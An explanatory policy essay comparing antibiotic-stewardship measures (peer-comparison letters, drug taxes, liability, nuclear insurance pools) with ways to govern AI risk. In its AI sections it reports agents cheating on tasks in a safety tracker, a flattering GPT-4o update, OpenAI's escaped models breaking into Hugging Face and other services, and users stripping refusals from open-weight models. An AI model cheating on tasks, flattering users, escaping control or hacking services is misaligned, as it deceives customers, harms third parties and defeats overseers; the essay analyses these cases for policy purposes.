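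In January 2022, researchers sent letters to about four-fifths of roughly 5,000 family doctors in Ontario, with a reminder a month later. The letters described each doctor's antibiotic prescribing for patients aged 65 and over. After a year, doctors who got letters prescribed 4 per cent less for that group than doctors who did not. Saqib, Ivers and colleagues (2025), in *Spillover From an Intervention on Antibiotic Prescribing for Family Physicians*, found a 7 per cent difference across patients of all ages. Average prescriptions rose between 2021 and 2022 in both groups, but they rose less among doctors who got letters (from 304 to 335) than among the rest (from 296 to 348). The researchers had not planned this analysis when they began the trial, and they estimated some prescriptions from a sample of pharmacies.

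Regular feedback to doctors does not always reduce antibiotic prescribing. Hemkens, Saccilotto and colleagues (2016), in *Personalized prescription feedback to reduce antibiotic overuse in primary care*, describe a national Swiss trial with 2,900 high-prescribing doctors. Glinz, Mc Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Antibiotic prescription monitoring and feedback in primary care in Switzerland*, report that two years of quarterly feedback made no significant difference to total use, although prescribing fell for older children in the first year and younger adults in the second. Swiss doctors already prescribed less than most in Europe, which left less room for improvement. A second trial by the same group, with 3,426 doctors and better data, also found no overall effect.

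Witt, Prakash-Asrani and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Peer Comparison Feedback and Hospitalist Antibiotic Prescribing*, studied 169 doctors in five hospitals around Atlanta. Every two months, each doctor got an email comparing their use of certain broad-spectrum antibiotics with the amount expected for their patients. The emails started at different times in different hospitals, so the researchers could separate their effect from any general trend.

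In a simple comparison, doctors prescribed 8 per cent less after the emails began. But they had already been cutting back, and after the researchers adjusted for that, the difference was only 3 per cent, which could easily have been chance. The result was similar for the 76 doctors who confirmed they had received and understood the reports. Witt and colleagues think the emails might have worked if specialists had also spoken to the heaviest prescribers. Their result is also a reason to be cautious about evidence without a comparison group, such as that for the Yellow Card.

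Across these trials, feedback seems to have a modest effect more often than not. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions* included seven trials of peer comparison among doctors, not all of them about antibiotics, and four found an improvement. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of trials in children's medicine, found that accountability and feedback had more consistent effects than communication training or digital tools alone.

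### After the feedback ends

Some of the benefit disappears when the feedback stops. Harrigan, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, studied 29 clinics in Pennsylvania where doctors had a training session and then monthly comparisons with their peers. Before the programme, 35.2 per cent of visits for respiratory illness ended with an antibiotic. The share fell to 23.0 per cent during the programme and rose to 28.9 per cent in the 14 months after its funding ran out, so the clinics lost about half the improvement.

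The mix of illnesses changed over those years, and the follow-up had no control group. But prescribing also rose for illnesses that rarely need antibiotics, from 11.3 to 14.4 per cent of visits. In Meeker's trial, needless prescribing rose from 4.8 to 6.3 per cent in the year after the peer-comparison emails stopped. Among doctors who had been writing justifications, it rose from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent. Comparison with peers may have a more lasting effect than asking doctors to justify their prescriptions.

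### The norm against using nuclear weapons

Governments, too, can be reluctant to break with what others do. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even against opponents that had none to retaliate with. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls this restraint the nuclear taboo and argues that leaders came to see the weapons as unacceptable as well as dangerous. Other scholars put more weight on fear of retaliation and of setting a precedent.

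Whatever its cause, nuclear restraint involves very few decision-makers. Nine states have nuclear weapons, their rivals watch them constantly, and the world would know within hours if one used a bomb. The public is less firmly opposed to nuclear use. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that about 60 per cent of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. The taboo is therefore poor evidence that a norm alone could restrain millions of unobserved people.

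### Conditions for comparison to work

Comparison works best when users belong to a known group of similar people or firms. They also need to accept the measure as fair, which is why the Atlanta researchers adjusted their figures for doctors with many patients with sepsis or kidney failure. Someone has to repeat the message, as the Pennsylvania clinics showed, and there should be a penalty available for people who ignore it. English doctors, who faced no penalty, cut their prescribing by about 3 per cent, while antibiotic use halved in Denmark's heaviest-using herds, where farmers did face one. Pigs and patients are too different for a clean comparison, but the timing of the Danish fall is consistent with the penalty having an effect.

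| Condition | AI developers | Businesses that use closed models | Anonymous users of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known peer group | Yes | Yes, the operator can group its customers | No |
| Fair measure | In part | Possible, with adjustments | No |
| Repeated contact | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalty in reserve | Weak, but growing | Yes, loss of access | Almost none |

A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers is a mixed case, because an industry regulator may know the business well even though the model's developer does not.

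### Public comparisons of AI developers

The companies that build the most capable models are an obvious peer group because they compete for the same customers and staff and follow one another's test scores closely. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
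|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google has models near both ends of the table, so a ranking of companies would depend heavily on which model represented each one. It also takes many runs to distinguish small gaps between models from luck. With 125 runs each, rates of about 1 and 4 per cent would amount to one cheat against five, which could easily be luck. With 2,000 runs each, the rates in the table would amount to 16 cheats against 82, which is very unlikely to be luck. The gap between the top three models and the bottom two is so wide that the number of runs hardly matters.

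Market pressure should work fairly well against cheating, because cheating hurts the customer. A company that pays an agent to fix its software does not want one that merely makes the tests pass. Customers have much less reason to care whether a model would help a stranger design a pathogen. As with antibiotics, most of the harm falls on other people, so pressure to improve a bad score on this risk would need to come from regulators, investors or the developer's own staff.

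Developers can also train for the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that before releasing Llama 4, Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a popular site where users vote for the better of two answers. A developer that tries many versions and publishes only the best score gains partly from luck. Evaluators can make such gaming harder by changing the scenarios regularly, keeping some of them secret, and testing the version that customers use.

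A company can rank first on safety and still have an unsafe product. When the Future of Life Institute graded leading AI companies on safety in July 2025, Anthropic came first with a C+. Moving every developer towards the best in the group helps reduce cumulative harm. But a regulator needs a fixed standard to prevent a catastrophe that one user could cause, because even the best model in the group may be too dangerous to release.

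Comparison can also lower standards. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to ensure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even so, the least careful developer could influence the standards of the others, much as doctors who learn that they prescribe fewer antibiotics than average may become less careful about prescribing them.

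AI engineers have no professional body to discourage them from helping to release an unsafe model. They need no licence to work, whereas doctors and vets can lose theirs for breaking professional rules.

### Model documentation

AI developers have a norm of publishing a document with each new model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards" in 2019 as short descriptions of a model's purpose, test results and limitations. The largest developers now publish longer "system cards", some of them hundreds of pages long, which also cover dangerous abilities and misbehaviour in tests. Outsiders can compare these documents.

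While the norm of publishing a model or system card at release was voluntary, developers followed it inconsistently. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card weeks later, and 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a public commitment. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The researchers had added new questions and companies by then, so the fall does not show that every developer became more secretive. As with Danish pigs, a change in the measure can look like a change in behaviour. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to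 95 for IBM.

Some governments now enforce the norm with penalties. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but the legal duty still matters because it gives officials a reason to ask questions and employees a rule to cite.

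Developers mostly write these documents about themselves, and people do not always describe their own conduct accurately. Wayop and colleagues asked 33 Dutch pig vets how closely they followed a guideline on treating a common infection, then checked prescription and laboratory records from 125 farms. The vets' answers did not fully match the records, particularly on when to treat whole groups of pigs. Farmers do not always follow the advice they get, so the vets were probably not lying. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could check system cards in a similar way.

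Documentation suits open-weight models as well as closed ones, and outsiders can verify more of it for open-weight models because they can rerun the tests on the same weights. But it describes the model as the developer released it, and many people who later alter a model and share their own version provide little or no documentation. Researchers found that fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a model card, although those that did accounted for about 90 per cent of downloads.

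### Businesses that use models

The operator of a closed model could send its business customers a letter like the one English doctors received. It might tell a debt-collection firm, for example, that its software produced a larger number of threatening messages than the software of 80 per cent of similar firms. The operator already has the logs, can group customers by industry, and can write to them every month at almost no cost.

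The benefit would probably be small without a penalty. Suppose the worst fifth of customers produce half of all harmful outputs, and a letter reduces theirs by 3.3 per cent, as in England. The total then falls by less than 2 per cent.

A scheme closer to the Yellow Card could do more, and payment companies have run one for years. Visa used to put a shop into a monitoring programme if customers disputed at least 100 payments in a month and these made up at least 0.9 per cent of its transactions. The shop then had to reduce its disputes or pay fees, and could eventually lose the right to accept cards. An AI operator could set a limit on harmful outputs per million requests, give customers a few months to get below it, and then require those still above it to pay for an outside audit.

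The limit would need to differ between industries. A company that tests network security will trigger far more warnings than a florist, just as a doctor who treats many patients with sepsis will prescribe more antibiotics. Customers might game the measure by splitting their traffic between accounts or adding harmless requests to lower the rate. A benchmark is a tool for reducing common harms. If a customer's requests suggested that it was building a weapon, the operator should block that customer at once instead of allowing it nine months to comply.

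### Anonymous users of downloaded models

None of the four conditions holds for people who run open-weight models privately, since nobody can send a comparison to an unknown user. A general appeal to behave responsibly might influence people who would otherwise be careless, but it probably won't deter somebody planning a crime, who already knows that most people disapprove.

People who alter models and share them under a username have peers and a reputation, but their norms can favour the opposite of what a regulator would want. One community ranking on Hugging Face, the UGI Leaderboard, scores models partly on how readily they answer questions that other models refuse. Many people have legitimate reasons to want such a model, including novelists who write about violence. But the prospect of a high ranking gives the people who make these models a reason to remove protections more thoroughly.

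## Liability, insurance and charges on use

A government can let people use a dangerous product but make them pay for the harm. Under liability law, victims sue for compensation after an accident. A charge on use applies earlier, when somebody buys or releases each unit, and requires no proof that the unit hurt anyone. Liability works well for hazards with few owners and obvious accidents, such as nuclear power stations. A charge can apply to people whom no victim could identify, such as the farmers and patients whose antibiotic use breeds resistance.

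### When lawsuits can replace inspectors

Courts apply two basic rules to accidents. Under strict liability, a person pays for any harm they cause, however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less care than the court expects.

Suppose a factory has a 2 per cent chance each year of an explosion that would do $10 million of damage to its neighbours, and safety equipment costing $50,000 a year would halve that chance. An owner who never pays for the damage has little reason to buy the equipment. An owner who does pay has good reason to buy it, because it saves an expected $100,000 a year. The law can make owners pay for any damage they cause (strict liability) or only for damage caused by a failure to take reasonable care (negligence). *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that either rule gives the owner reason to buy the equipment if courts judge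 correctly how much care is worthwhile. Under negligence, however, Shavell notes that an owner who bought the equipment pays nothing for the explosions that still happen. The owner can therefore ignore the remaining $100,000 a year of expected damage when deciding whether to build a second factory.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four tests for choosing between liability and regulation. One is whether companies or regulators know more about the risk. If a company understands its own processes better than regulators do, liability lets it choose the cheapest precautions, whereas regulators may demand the wrong ones.

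Another test is whether the injurer could pay for the harm. Suppose a company worth $20 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. It has no financial reason to spend $50 million to remove the risk, although everyone else would gain if it did.

Liability also fails if victims are unlikely to sue, either because they don't know who hurt them or because each has lost too little. A court can partly correct for this by raising damages. If an injurer has a probability *q* of having to pay for harm *h*, damages of *h*/*q* restore the right incentive. An injurer whom victims identify one time in ten would then pay ten times the harm, provided it could afford to.

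The last way to compare liability and regulation is by what they cost to run. Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives through the liability system, a dollar or more goes to lawyers and other costs. But these costs arise only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to pay inspectors every year.

Shavell concluded that liability should mainly govern ordinary accidents, and that regulators should directly restrict activities with serious risks to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that combining liability and regulation is generally best, because each makes up for some of the other's failures. Abelkop reached a similar view of pollution in *Tort Law as an Environmental Policy Instrument* (2014), but warned that evidence on how much liability reduces harm is scarce.

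### Who pays for a nuclear accident

A single nuclear accident can cost more than the operator is worth, so the operator may be unable to pay for the damage. In the 1950s this risk also deterred investors and insurers. Governments responded with special liability laws that make claims simple for victims but limit how much the industry must pay.

The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 require each member state to make the operator of a nuclear plant solely liable for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. Lawyers call this channelling. Victims don't have to prove fault or work out which contractor to sue, and the operator must carry insurance or other financial security. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the minimum sums in the Paris system as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state where the plant stands and €300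 million from the member states together.

The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the Act, the operator's insurance covers anyone a court holds responsible, including suppliers, although the operator isn't formally solely liable. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an accident extraordinary, the operator loses the right to argue that it took proper care. The Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the sums available for one accident as of July 2025.

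| Source of money | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Shared second layer | Reactor owners, up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors | about $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5 per cent | The same owners | about $750 million |
| Further relief | Congress decides at the time | no fixed amount |

Reactor owners pay nothing into the shared layer until damage from an accident exceeds $500 million. They then owe retrospective premiums in equal shares (Congressional Research Service, 2025). An accident causing $10 billion in damage would leave $9.5 billion for the shared layer, or $100 million per reactor.

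The worst American nuclear accident so far, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, did not draw on the shared layer. Insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

Critics call the cap a subsidy. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that the cap makes the public bear much of the financial risk, and that pooling gives an operator no reason to consider the dangers of its own site. In the $10 billion example, the careless operator would owe the same $100 million for its reactor as the operator of a well-run reactor across the country. The magazine *Regulation* (2002) also describes the Act as an implicit subsidy.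 The subsidy's size is hard to establish because nobody knows the chance of a disaster. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 per reactor per year in 2008, while two economists had estimated roughly $22 million in 1990.

One defence of the cap is that full compensation would remove a reason to live away from reactors, so a limit prevents some losses at low cost (Econlib, 2016). The argument holds only if residents expect to bear the loss, but Congress has undertaken to consider relief beyond the cap.

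Even without a cap on liability, an operator can't pay more than it owns. Japan sets no limit on nuclear liability, but before the 2011 disaster it required the owner of the Fukushima plant to have only ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion. The government had to advance the money through a new public body, which the company and other Japanese operators are repaying over decades. The American pool arranges similar funding before an accident happens, and victims of an accident at a small operator's plant could collect far more from the pool than from the operator alone.

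American operators have other reasons to avoid an accident. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, and the owner lost a reactor that had run for only a few months. The industry then founded an institute to inspect its members' plants, and plants that score poorly pay more for property insurance. So the criticism that operators are subsidized is fair, but the claim that pooling removes all their incentive to prevent accidents is overstated.

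### Why nobody sues over antibiotic resistance

A person who catches a resistant infection can't trace it to the prescription that made it resistant. The bacteria may have passed through many people, animals and hospitals, and been exposed to antibiotics in thousands of them. Genetic tests can sometimes show which patient infected another, but not whose course of treatment, years earlier, gave the resistant strain its advantage.

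Liability law normally requires a link between one person's act and another's loss, but courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, claim damages from its manufacturers in proportion to market share, because nobody could tell which company had made which pills. DES was defective, however, whereas most antibiotics work as intended and the patients who took them often needed them.

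Even perfect tracing would produce few lawsuits. Michaelidis and colleagues estimate the harm at $13 per prescription, far less than the cost of a lawyer's letter. Nearly everyone who suffers from resistance has also taken antibiotics, so plaintiffs and defendants would mostly be the same people.

The liability doctors do face can encourage overuse of antibiotics. A patient who develops sepsis after a doctor refuses antibiotics may sue, while the strangers who benefit from that refusal will never know about it. The law therefore gives a cautious doctor a reason to prescribe. Patients can sue hospitals for poor hygiene because that harm can be traced to a specific place and culprit.

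### Charging for total pollution

Regulators of water pollution also face harm they can't trace. When fertiliser washes off many farms into one lake, officials can measure the total pollution but not each farm's share. The economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a solution that requires measuring only the total. She presented it in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1985), a conference paper that a journal published in 1988. In the simplest version, as Karp puts it, each firm pays a tax on every unit of everyone's combined pollution.

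Suppose ten farms each release 10 kg of phosphorus a year into a lake, and every kilogram does $50 of damage. Preventing the first kilogram costs a farm $12, the second $24, the third $36, the fourth $48 and the fifth $60. It is worth preventing four kilograms per farm, because the fifth costs more to prevent than the damage it would do. Officials therefore set a target of 60 kg for the lake and charge every farm $50 for each kilogram by which the lake's total exceeds it.

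If all ten farms prevent four kilograms, each spends $120 and pays no charge. If one farm does nothing, it saves the $120, but the lake receives 64 kg and the farm owes $200, so it is better off cooperating. If officials instead split the $50 among the ten farms, each would save only $5 by preventing a kilogram that costs at least $12. Every farm would then leave the work to its neighbours, which economists call free riding. Segerson's charge prevents this by making every farm pay the full damage.

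But one careless farmer also costs each of the nine careful ones $200, so officials collect $2,000 for $200 of damage. A wet year that washes an extra 10 kg into the lake costs every farmer $500, whatever they did. The scheme also fails if farmers don't believe their own efforts will affect the measurement.

Florida tried something similar under a 1994 law. Farms in a district south of Lake Okeechobee paid a tax on each acre and earned credits against it when the whole district cut its phosphorus by more than 25 per cent. The district usually beat that target. But the state also required the farms to change how they used fertiliser and managed water, so the credits may explain little of the improvement.

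Charging each user for the whole group's excess produces absurd bills when there are millions of users. If Americans filled 10 million more antibiotic prescriptions than a national target allowed, and each patient owed $13 for every excess prescription, each patient would owe $130 million. This kind of charge suits a small group whose members can each change the total and watch one another.

### Taxing veterinary antibiotics

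When nobody can observe pollution, officials can tax something they can measure, such as purchases of a polluting input. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2003) lists input taxes among the main substitutes for taxing the pollution itself. A farmer pays an antibiotic tax on every purchase, whatever the neighbours do, so free riding doesn't weaken the incentive to buy less. Free riding can still weaken political support for the tax, since each country's farmers bear the cost while everyone else shares the benefit.

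Denmark has taxed veterinary medicines at different rates by type of drug since 2013. The rate is 10.8 per cent for antibiotics that are critically important to human medicine, 5.5 per cent for most others and 0.8 per cent for simple penicillins, while vaccines are untaxed. The different rates discourage farmers from switching to a drug that is more important for treating people.

These rates are probably too low to change total use much. Thomas Van Boeckel and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a fee of 50 per cent of the price would cut global antibiotic use in farm animals by 31 per cent and raise between $1.7 billion and $4.6 billion a year. If the effect is proportional to the rate, the two higher Danish rates would reduce use by roughly 3 and 7 per cent.

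A tax on human antibiotics would be harder to justify. By Michaelidis and colleagues' figures, the rate would be about 65 per cent on an average $20 prescription. Insured patients would hardly notice it, but poor people without insurance might go without a drug they needed.

### Why a tax on AI use would miss its target

Taxing every dose of an antibiotic makes sense because each one can add a little to resistance. Most AI requests harm nobody, so a tax on them would fall mainly on legitimate users, such as translators and programmers, and would barely affect criminals. A 50 per cent tax would raise the cost of one of AISI's simulated network attacks with DeepSeek V4-Pro from $1.19 to about $1.79, a trivial increase for anyone hoping to extort a million dollars. People who run open-weight models on their own computers would avoid the tax.

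Segerson's charge looks more promising for the few companies that run the most capable closed models. A government could charge each of them according to the national total of AI-enabled fraud, which would give them a reason to share information about criminals. But victims often don't know whether AI played any part. Fraud committed with open-weight models would also raise the charge, like the rain in the farm example, and the companies could do nothing to stop it.

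### Lawsuits against AI developers

Liability works better where a victim can point to one company and one model. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and was willing to treat the app as a product. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Both families had records of the conversations, so they knew which model their child had used and what it had written. They still had to show that the company was at fault or its product was defective, and that this contributed to the death.

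Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle the Florida case and several others. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, October 2026) noted that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy. Anyone with an unpaid claim against a bankrupt company has to share its remaining assets with other creditors.

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) describes the question of responsibility as novel. OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise its models were to blame, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*). The models had also breached several other services. By September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic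 Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

Porcaro argues that American courts could apply an existing rule, strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, to advanced AI. The rule covers activities such as blasting with explosives, where some danger remains even when people take great care. Victims would not have to prove what a careful AI laboratory would have done, which few judges are equipped to decide. Developers would also have to take into account the harm that remains after all reasonable precautions.

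Kahn compares strict liability for AI to the law on keeping a tiger, whose owner has to pay if it mauls somebody. He also warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage open-source AI, and might push AI companies to take over their customers' lines of business.

Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that the law can hold OpenAI responsible because it owned and ran the agents, but that a victim has nobody to sue when an agent has no identifiable owner and runs on rented servers. This distinction matters for open-weight models.

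### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict product liability to software placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A victim has to prove that a defect in the software caused damage, but not that anyone was at fault. The rules apply whether the software is stored on a device or runs on a remote server, and they treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

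The directive makes defects and causal links easier to prove. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link was likely. The company may then try to rebut the presumption.

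Companies have defences too. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It can also argue that the defect appeared after it released the product, unless the cause was software or a missing safety update still under its control. An operator that can change a closed model every day will find that second argument hard to use.

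Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data not used for work. Hugging Face therefore could not have used it to recover the cost of the break-in it suffered. The directive probably does not cover money lost to AI-assisted fraud either.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that its maker develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby should be exempt. It is much less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers. IAPP (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A model may also not qualify as free and open-source if its licence forbids certain uses, as Meta's does.

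EU members have until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Some will miss that deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A victim generally can't rely on a directive alone to sue a private company, so a delay would leave Austrians with the old law for now.

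The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover testing and development as well as products on sale. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly sets requirements for companies and lets officials fine them, and fines don't compensate victims. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, about the gaps left by the directive's withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the firms that build, adapt and sell an AI system.

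### American proposals

Some bills in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, and others would limit it. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act that June. It would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers published enough information about those products. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a later bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for both the companies that make advanced models and the people who use them. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

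Sam Altman has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. The framework would cover OpenAI, but it could burden smaller developers more because they have less money to pay claims.

Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape a claim by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

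### Insurers' exclusions

Insurance can cover damages that an injurer cannot afford, and an insurer that inspects its customers can charge the careless ones more. Insurers have been wary of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

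Insurers worry most that one fault in a popular model could hurt thousands of customers at once. They can easily cover house fires because fires in different towns rarely happen on the same day. A faulty update to a closed model reaches all its users at about the same time, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did.

American home and business insurance policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but because the Price-Anderson system covers them instead. No comparable system covers the losses that AI exclusions leave uninsured. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes copying the nuclear arrangement for AI disasters and near-disasters. The developer of a frontier model would be solely and strictly liable up to a limit and would have to carry insurance. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also finds nuclear power the closest parallel for frontier AI, and stresses that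 the comparison is with power stations, not weapons.

The largest developers could afford such a scheme. If five of them shared a second layer of $15 billion, each would owe at most $3 billion after a disaster. The companies would then have a reason to watch one another's safety, as reactor owners do. Deciding when the scheme should pay is a harder problem. Instruments can locate a release of radiation, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

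### One death and six possible defendants

Channelling works because a reactor always has an operator, but a published model has no equivalent. In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a model's weights, and somebody removes its refusals and uploads the new version to a hosting site. A criminal gang downloads it, rents servers and locks a hospital's records for ransom. A patient dies because a blood test result arrives too late. In 2024, a ransomware attack on a London laboratory company contributed to a death in much the same way, though AI is not known to have been involved.

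| Possible defendant | Can the family find them? | Can they pay? | Could they have prevented the death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if investigators identify the model | Usually, if it is a large company | Before release |
| Modifier | Often only a username | Seldom | Perhaps, but others can make the same change |
| Hosting site | Yes | In part | Only by removing the file before it spread |
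| Server company | If investigators trace the attack | Often | In part, by checking who its customers were |
| Gang | Seldom | Seldom, once it has hidden the money | Yes |
| Hospital | Yes | Yes | In part, by updating its systems |

The gang deserves most of the blame but will probably never appear in court. The person who modified the model may be a teenager in another country. Under the EU directive, a person who substantially changes a product and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability, but someone who shares a modified model as a hobby does not. American law would probably protect the hosting site from claims over files that users upload, and EU law generally protects it until it learns that a file is illegal.

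The family could still sue the hospital or the developer. They might win against the hospital if it had neglected its computers. To win against the developer, they would have to identify the model, which may not be possible from an encrypted hospital network. The developer could argue that the model's refusals worked until a stranger removed them, and that the gang would otherwise have used a rival model. A European court might find the original model defective because the removal was so predictable, but no court has settled the point.

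### Would developer liability end open release?

The argument for making developers liable is that, before a model is published, only its developer can prevent every later misuse. The developer also knows more about the model than any regulator, and chooses whether to filter the training data, test an altered version or release the model in stages. Without liability, it gains publicity and customers from a release while other people bear the losses. Strict liability would make it weigh those losses too, and would have little effect on harmless models.

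The argument against making open-weight developers liable is that they can't recover the cost from users, who download the model for free. The operator of a closed model that expects 10 cents of liability per customer can add 10 cents to the price. At 10 cents per download, gpt-oss-120b's three million monthly downloads would cost OpenAI about $3.6 million a year. OpenAI could afford that, but a university or a start-up might not. Their insurers couldn't observe how people use the model, and the developers couldn't fix copies already downloaded. Many developers would stop publishing weights, and hospitals, translators and researchers would lose models that had caused no harm.

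Unlimited liability would probably end most open releases by small developers and lead large ones to hold back their strongest models. To avoid this, lawmakers could limit strict liability to models that exceed a danger threshold in tests before release, cap that liability, and require insurance. A developer that could not find an insurer for such a model would have a strong reason not to release it.

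This would still do little about developers abroad. An American family with a judgment against a Chinese company would struggle to collect. When a manufacturer is foreign, the EU directive also makes the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative liable. But a person in Berlin who downloads weights directly from a server in China may not have an importer to sue.

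## Reducing the need and the damage

Besides changing how people use a dangerous product, governments can change the surroundings in which they use it. With antibiotics, this means preventing infections so that fewer people and animals need treatment. With AI, it includes fixing software flaws, replacing weak encryption and checking orders for synthetic DNA. Such measures can help even when a criminal can't be identified and made to pay for an attack. A hospital that has updated its software, for example, may escape the attack altogether.

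### Fewer infections, fewer prescriptions

Vaccines reduce antibiotic resistance in two ways. They prevent some infections that are already resistant, and they prevent illnesses for which a doctor would have prescribed antibiotics, so the other bacteria in the patient's body aren't exposed to the drugs. Even a flu vaccine helps, because doctors often prescribe antibiotics for flu needlessly.

In 2000 the United States began vaccinating young children against pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis. Among children under two, severe infections with strains that penicillin could not reliably kill fell from 70.3 per 100,000 in 1999 to 13.1 in 2004. The vaccine covered only seven of the more than 90 types of pneumococcus, and infections with one of the others roughly quadrupled in the same age group. A newer vaccine added that type in 2010.

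Joseph Lewnard and colleagues estimated in 2020 that vaccines against pneumococcus and rotavirus, which causes diarrhoea, prevented about 37 million antibiotic-treated illnesses a year among young children in low- and middle-income countries. In a 2024 *Lancet* series on antimicrobial resistance, Lewnard's team estimated that better hygiene in hospitals and clinics would prevent about 337,000 deaths a year in those countries, universal access to clean water and sanitation 248,000, and wider use of childhood vaccines 182,000. Together, these measures would prevent about three-quarters of a million deaths a year, or roughly a sixth of the 4.71 million in which resistant infections play a part.

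These figures come from models that assume countries could carry out each measure everywhere. Still, they are far larger than the 38,000 deaths that Singer and colleagues associated with a 10 per cent cut in antibiotic use. The two estimates measure different things, since preventing an infection protects the patient whether or not the bacteria are resistant. Prevention also reduces the number of patients to whom doctors must refuse antibiotics.

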